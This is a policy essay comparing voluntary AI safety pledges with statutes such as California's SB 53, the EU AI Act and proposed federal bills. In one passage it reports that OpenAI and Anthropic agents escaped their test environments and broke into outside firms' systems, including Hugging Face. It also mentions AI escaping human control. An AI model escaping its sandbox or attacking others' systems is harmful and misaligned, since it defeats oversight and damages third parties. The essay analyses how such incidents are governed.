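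A government that buys AI wants it to be safe, but also powerful and obedient. Procurement is therefore likely to work better for promises that protect the customer, such as good security, than for those that limit what the customer may do.

### Reasonable care

A person harmed by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence if the developer failed to take reasonable care. Parents of teenagers who died after long conversations with chatbots have brought such claims against OpenAI and Character.AI. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and Altman, arguing that they could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by warning the police about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. These cases concern harm to particular people, and no court has yet had to decide what counts as reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe.

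Voluntary commitments can influence whether a court finds a company negligent, because courts look at what other companies in the industry do. If most frontier developers test their models for biological weapons risks before release, a developer that skips the test will find it hard to explain why. A company's failure to follow its own safety framework may also count against it, though it doesn't prove negligence by itself.

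A court can find a company negligent even if it followed common practice. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios lost their barges in a storm off the American coast. Few tugs carried proper radios at the time, but a federal appeals court held in 1932 that the owners should have provided them, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could comply fully with the White House accord and still be negligent, if a judge thought the accord demanded too little.

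Learned Hand, the judge who wrote that opinion, later expressed reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that an extra month of testing costs $5 million and would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 million, so the company should do the testing. If the chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss falls to $1 million and the company may skip it.

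Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe well, so plaintiffs may use executives' public warnings as evidence that the danger was foreseeable. But Amodei's 25% estimate is for AI as a whole, so it is of little use to a judge deciding how much one test of one model would have reduced the danger.

Negligence law has a more basic weakness as a protection against catastrophe. It makes a careless company pay for the damage, but a company can't pay more than it owns. If insurers can't cover the rest, as Anthropic's prospectus suggests, the developer has less reason to be careful than the size of the possible loss would justify. No lawsuit would be possible after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

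### From the Seoul promise to California law

Legislators can avoid some of this uncertainty by writing the promise into a statute. The best example is the practice of publishing a safety framework. It began as Anthropic's own policy in 2023 and became a promise to governments at Seoul in 2024. California's SB 53 then made it compulsory for large frontier developers from January 2026.

A company faces a civil penalty if it fails to publish a framework or breaks the one it has published, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains that the attorney general enforces the penalties, so private citizens can't sue for them.

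The statute also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it or whether they comply with their frameworks, according to the law firm ZwillGen. While considering the bill, legislators added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The exception protects a company that honestly and reasonably misjudged what its model could do.

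Legislators also weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the heavier duties. They also kept companies' assessments of internally used models from the public, though state officials receive confidential summaries. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required outside audits and, for some models, a "kill switch".

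California's SB 53 left out the most demanding part of the Seoul promise, which was to stop if a model remained too dangerous. The law requires a developer to explain its thresholds and safeguards, but the developer's framework does not have to include any condition for stopping. In effect, California required companies to do the part of the promise they were already keeping fairly well.

There is no sign yet of a fine under SB 53, but there has been at least one public accusation. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. Before SB 53, this would have been only a matter of reputation, like Google's late safety report in 2025. Now the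 attorney general can investigate it as a possible breach of the law. Bonta nevertheless based his November suit on the older laws, which let him seek larger penalties and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same structure as California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California usually allows 15 days. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), an article in The Paypers, puts the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million.

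Illinois took the idea of an outside check further. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027, and it requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. No other state had required this, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

In the White House accord, the companies also promised to hire external auditors, and they are due to do so a year before the Illinois requirement starts. This could help the law work well by giving auditors time to learn how to examine an AI company. But the companies could also use that year to establish an undemanding audit and then argue that Illinois should accept it.

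### The European code of practice

The European Union has combined a voluntary text with binding duties from the start. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, provides that detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

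Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the code. A company that signs can use the code to show that it meets its legal duties. One that refuses must convince the Commission that it meets them in some other way, and can expect more questions. The Commission can now fine developers, and may consider a company's commitment to the code when it sets the amount.

The safety chapter applies only to the most capable models. A signatory must write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office and usually bring in independent evaluators. The signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of a model's weights, within five days, and a serious disruption of critical infrastructure caused by its model within two. The code also keeps a version of the Seoul promise to stop, because a company may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.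 The company still writes its own test of what is acceptable, as at Seoul, but a European regulator can read that test and object.

The Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

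Meta still had to follow the law after its refusal, but it could comply by other means, so refusing hurt the company less than it might seem.

### Whether companies will promise less

If courts and regulators can punish a company for breaking its promises, its easiest response may be to make fewer promises or word them more loosely. Lawyers will advise companies to write "aims to" instead of "will". The companies that signed the White House accord already used "aim" when writing about their board committees, although breaking the accord carried no penalty.

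Anthropic's handling of its frameworks gives the objection some support. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary document. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments says the older policy describes what the company considers best practice, even where this goes beyond the law. The page lists thresholds for AI that automates AI research under the voluntary policy alone. AISI's warning in November was about that kind of AI, so the company may have left one of its most important promises outside the document that California can most easily enforce. The separation may not fully protect the company, since the ban on misleading statements covers what it says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

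Anthropic also removed its promise to pause in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. The company attributed the change to competition, though the timing makes the law look like a possible cause. In an interview quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Other developers had loosened their frameworks before SB 53 passed, so competition can weaken a promise even without a law.

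Losing some promises may be worthwhile if companies keep more of the rest. In the earlier example, a company broke a promise that cost 30 to keep because it had a 0.5 chance of getting caught and would then lose only 40. A fine of 25 would raise the expected penalty from 20 to 0.5 × 65 = 32.5, which is more than 30, so the company would keep its promise. A company that never meant to keep the promise might refuse to make it, but the public would lose little and would learn which companies were serious.

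Enforcement does more damage if it discourages companies that would have kept their word from making promises. They might fear an expensive lawsuit over an honest mistake, or a regulator who reads a promise more strictly than they meant it. SB 53's exception for good faith reduces this fear. So does an American rule of evidence that usually stops plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent.

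The objection is strongest where companies decide what to promise, and SB 53 leaves them a good deal of freedom to do so. A developer must have a framework, but an unambitious one is easier to comply with than a demanding one. Legislators could address this by setting minimum contents for every framework, such as a condition for halting development. Companies could still promise more, but they could no longer reduce their legal risk by promising almost nothing.

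Frank warnings are harder to protect than promises. The November suit uses executives' estimates of catastrophic risk as evidence against them, and Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust suit over their public support for slowing down. A statute can require a company to publish a framework, but it can't easily make a chief executive tell the public how worried he is, and these suits give his lawyers good reason to advise against it.

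## What statutes add, and whether voluntary measures delay them

Courts can enforce only the promises companies have made, so a company can protect itself by promising less. A statute removes this option because it applies to every company that fits its definitions. But voluntary measures might make a legislature either more or less likely to pass one.

### What only a statute can do

Microsoft and Amazon stayed out of the White House accord and faced no consequences. Mistral and Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks and still had not published them two years later. Meta refused to sign the European code of practice, but it has to obey the EU's AI Act anyway. This wider coverage is probably the most important thing a statute adds, because the developer most likely to cause a catastrophe may also be the least likely to volunteer.

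The AI Act gives the European Commission several powers that no pledge could create. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself if the documents leave doubts. It can require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or sending misleading answers. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million, whereas California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation.

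A voluntary tester such as AISI has none of these powers. The American government forced two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, but it used export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign rivals. A statute written for AI could protect developers as well as the public by setting out in advance which dangers justify stopping a model, who decides and how a company can appeal.

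### The first test of the European rules

The Commission may soon use its new powers. In October 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* reported on the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had escaped test environments that summer and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could begin that month and would cover the attacks on Hugging Face and three other firms.

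It is less certain that the companies broke the Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents at all. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test. The Commission could point out that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, belongs to a family that OpenAI released to the public in July. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything on real companies, since its agents escaped by accident.

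If the exemption does apply, Europe's statute has the same gap before release as most of the voluntary commitments. The risk that most worried AISI in November, AI that speeds up AI research inside the laboratory, would then fall largely outside both, and the statute's enforcement powers would be of little use against it.

### Surviving a change of government

Biden's executive order of October 2023 was binding while it was in force. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents broad powers over industry for national defence, to require developers to report on their most powerful models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but had not finalized it when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to identify policies made under the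 order that they could suspend or rescind.

The voluntary measures from the same period lasted longer. The companies' 2023 promises did not depend on who was president, and the American testing institute survived under a new name. This is only weak evidence that pledges are more durable than executive orders, because Trump had little reason to cancel promises that required nothing of his government, and nobody was checking whether companies kept them.

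A federal statute would have been much harder to remove, because repeal requires a vote in both houses of Congress and usually 60 votes in the Senate. A hostile president can still weaken a statute by understaffing the responsible agency or declining to enforce the rules. CAISI is especially exposed because it has no statute of its own, and the White House was able to remove its new head after four days. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, which Khan criticised, OpenAI asks Congress to make CAISI permanent, with its own legal authority and budget.

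### What statutes cost

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Congress has also been slow. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits.

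Legislators can write and introduce a bill quickly when they want to, but the later steps are harder. In June 2026, members of the House circulated the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced its core provisions as the FRONTIER Act. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the gap at seven weeks and calls this fast for Congress on any subject. More than four months later, Trahan had rewritten the bill and Obernolte was no longer formally a sponsor.

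A statute can also be out of date before it takes effect. The first draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission wrote it before ChatGPT existed. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, the EU "scrambled to modify" the draft when generative AI became popular. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, argues that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers to detailed rules.

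Legislators can reduce this problem by having an agency update the details. In the United States they need to delegate explicitly, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended courts' practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. An agency with wide discretion can respond to new dangers faster than Congress, but it can also loosen the rules after an election.

Industry can shape a statute in its own favor, as it can a pledge. OpenAI's blueprint asks for real obligations, including yearly audits and protection for whistleblowers, but it leaves OpenAI the final decision about its own products. CAISI's mandatory evaluation would end in recommendations and could not block a release, and states could no longer regulate the same frontier risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, notes that the blueprint covers liability for severe harm in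 a single principle, although liability is what would give its other duties consequences.

Freedman's verifiers could face a similar pressure. If developers choose and pay them, verifiers can win customers by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, a government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. The government would need to hire enough people, which the United States has not yet done.

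Regulatory capture is a drawback of statutes, but it gives governments little reason to prefer voluntary measures. Mark Zuckerberg circulated the first draft of the White House accord within a week and without a public hearing. A bill, by contrast, goes through committees, and opponents can read it and propose amendments.

Finally, statutes have limited reach abroad. An American statute could cover the leading American laboratories, which account for much of the danger, but not the Chinese ones. Developers can also respond by withholding products. In 2024, Meta declined to release a new model in the EU and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Voluntary measures do little better abroad, since no leading Chinese developer has joined the White House accord, though a diplomatic agreement might reach companies that neither American nor EU law can.

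### Do pledges displace laws?

Some people worry that voluntary pledges delay laws by making them seem less urgent. The best experimental evidence on this is about pollution. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how voters, activists and government officials responded when companies voluntarily limited their pollution. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

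Governments want every AI developer to sign a pledge, but according to the finding about full membership, a pledge that everyone signs is also the most likely to persuade people that they don't need a law. Without Microsoft and Amazon, the White House accord is weaker, and perhaps also less of an obstacle to legislation.

The experiments give stronger evidence of cause and effect than comparing countries with and without pledges would, because the researchers controlled what participants learned. But they measured survey answers rather than legislative votes, and people may think differently about extinction than about pollution. Malhotra and colleagues also say their results show the limits of private regulation as a way for companies to influence policy.

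In experiments on practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, however, news that companies had adopted a practice could increase public support for a law requiring it, though the effect varied with people's politics. A pledge may show voters that a problem is real and that companies can afford to fix it.

Even if a pledge delays a law, it may be worth having. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a model by the economists Egorov and Harstad, self-regulation saves the cost of administering rules but also leads to delay. A simple calculation shows how these effects could balance for AI. Suppose a law would arrive in T years without a pledge, and the pledge delays it by D years but gives a fraction f of the law's protection in the meantime. The public gains f for T + D years and loses the full protection of the law for D years, so the pledge does more good than harm if

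D < f × T / (1 − f)

If a pledge gives 30% of the protection a law would, and the law is two years away, the pledge is worth having as long as it delays the law by less than about ten months. If the law is six months away, a delay of more than about two and a half months makes the public worse off. A pledge therefore becomes less useful and more harmful as a legislature gets closer to acting. This calculation treats every year as equally dangerous. If the danger from AI is growing quickly, the acceptable delay is shorter because protection in later years matters more.

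### The events of 29 September 2026

On the day Trump and the six companies signed the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected and blocked the bill, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The timing alone does not show that the accord was the reason.

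The timing does not support this. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a separate AI safety bill as early as the following week. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation. A day later, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the November elections.

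Zuckerberg's draft came later, since writing the accord took about a week. The Senate talks had also stopped before anyone signed the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported at 4:43 a.m. on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that he was frustrated by the delay. Amy Klobuchar, his Democratic partner in the talks, also expected no committee action before the election.

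Warner's request was also unlikely to succeed whenever he made it. Senators often ask for unanimous consent on a disputed bill to make an opponent object in public. The accord may have made Cruz's objection easier to defend, but he probably would have objected without it.

The failure in Congress may have partly caused the accord. It left the president free to offer his own measure without competing with a bill, and the companies could sign without worrying that a strict federal law was close. The accord could still have reduced the pressure for legislation afterwards. Duball's report that the United States would keep to self-regulation fits this view better than anything that happened in the Senate that day.

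If the accord did make Congress complacent, the effect had faded by December, when Congress had three serious bills before it. The accord could still delay legislation, because none of those bills is law. Its first deadlines fall around the time a new Congress begins work, and opponents of the bills will then be able to say that the industry is already doing what legislators want.

### Do pledges prepare the way for laws?

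A pledge can also improve a later law. Companies and officials learn which rules work in practice, and officials gain the expertise to enforce them. Vague promises also help, because when they fail, legislators learn what to specify, as California did in defining frontier models by computing power.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

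| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sponsors** | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican; still a discussion draft |
| **Main approach** | No binding federal safety standards | A licence before each release | Government safety standards |
| **Who tests models** | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
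| **Limits on the pace of development** | None reported | None reported | CAISI could set them |

The SAFE AI Act is the most demanding. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them, which would close the gap that may limit the European investigations. CAISI could limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

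Several of these ideas began as voluntary measures, but the most important ones did not:

| Provision | Earlier voluntary version | What a law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on models and published safety frameworks | White House commitments of 2023; Seoul commitments of 2024 | A duty for companies that never promised them |
| Government testing before release | Agreements with CAISI since 2024 | No right to refuse |
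| Evaluators inside companies | Anthropic's and OpenAI's offers of September 2026 | Officials whom a company cannot send away |
| Power to block a model | The Seoul promise to stop if risks stayed too high | A decision by the government, not the company |
| Limits on the pace of development | Amodei's proposal, but no agreed limit | A binding limit for every developer |
| Liability for what models do | None | A reason to be careful where no rule applies |

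The first two rows fit the preparation argument well. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports in the original FRONTIER Act, and companies had already tried most of these. OpenAI makes the connection explicitly in its blueprint, naming the White House commitments, CAISI's testing and the state laws as a foundation and arguing that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments".

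Outside audits developed in the opposite order. FRONTIER proposed them in July, and Illinois required them the same month, two months before companies promised in the accord to use auditors. Legislators may have made that promise easier, because a company that expects an audit to become compulsory gives up little by agreeing to one early.

The last three rows show the limits of preparation. Companies never tested a government veto or a binding speed limit because they had no reason to volunteer for one. If legislators only write into law what companies have already tried, they will mostly get the promises companies found easy, as California did. The SAFE AI Act was written without waiting for a voluntary version, which also means there is no trial to learn from.

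The bill's main weakness is timing. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most other measures would start only 18 months after the bill passed. If Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would take effect around the end of 2028. Voluntary testing and audits would have to cover much of the gap.

A weak law can also displace a stronger one. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while offering a federal testing programme that companies could decline. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought blocking state laws made it harmful overall. Brendan Steinhauser of the safety group Alliance for Secure AI similarly objected,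 in a story carried by ArcaMax, that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The three December proposals avoid this problem.

### What experts told RAND

The research organisation RAND asked 24 American experts on AI technology and policy which measures would best reduce the chance of a catastrophe (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the group thinks and then answer again. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, the experts judged how desirable and feasible 11 kinds of legal and policy measures were.

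Voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks ranked as the two most promising approaches. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors ranked last. The experts considered most of the measures uncertain on both counts, and became more doubtful about feasibility over successive rounds. They also thought Congress and the president were unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years.

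The result is useful to someone with limited time and money who wants to achieve something soon, but it is not evidence that voluntary standards reduce risk more than mandatory ones would if a government adopted both. A strict rule can rank low because experts think it would work badly or because they think it won't pass, and the overall ranking combines both judgments.

The experts also answered when federal regulation looked especially unlikely, just as Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws on frontier AI, and Illinois requires the audits that the experts ranked near the bottom. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in the policy debate after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. A new panel might still dislike mandatory audits, but it would have better reason to think governments can adopt them.

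Experts who call a law unrealistic can also make it less likely to pass, because if campaigners stop asking for it, legislators will hear less demand. Romanosky and colleagues recommend measures that don't need the federal government, such as well-designed disclosure programmes. They also suggest legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who look for flaws in AI systems. A company can promise not to sue these researchers, but only legislators can fully protect them from computer crime laws.

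### Whether to rely on voluntary measures

Not all defenders of self-regulation think a pledge is enough. Londono, writing for the Cato Institute, called the accord a positive step in many ways but acknowledged that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The case for letting companies go first is strongest where they know far more than officials do and the right rule is still unclear, as with methods for testing whether a model will deceive its users. The case is much weaker for incident reporting, because companies already know when an agent has broken into someone else's system, and setting a deadline for telling the government requires no new research.

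Voluntary arrangements can be at least as burdensome as a statute. If Adam Thierer of R Street is right that the government's reviews in summer 2026 amounted to licensing, people who favour free markets have a reason to want a narrow statute. A company that holds back a model at an official's request has no published rule to rely on and no decision to appeal. Hashim and colleagues observe that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the Trump administration's approach, which would at least put the conditions in writing.

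Alex Pascal, the accord's critic at Harvard, sees little use in promises not backed by liability or regulation. Developers have weakened their promises to pause, which supports his view on the most expensive precautions. But he seems to go too far on cheaper ones, since voluntary testing found flaws that developers then fixed. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so the larger the possible loss, the more preventive regulation matters compared with liability.

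Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put less weight on controlling developers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, they argue that AI is transformative but that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on the models' capabilities. They want institutions to reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can keep treating patients during a cyberattack is safer whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or no AI.

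Resilience doesn't depend on promises from developers, so much of the argument about pledges and statutes doesn't apply to it. It does need money and often legal duties, such as the security rules in Britain's cyber bill. It works best against repeated attacks, because defenders have time to learn from the early ones. It offers less protection if an AI system escapes human control and obstructs recovery. People who think that is likely have a stronger reason to want limits on what developers may build.
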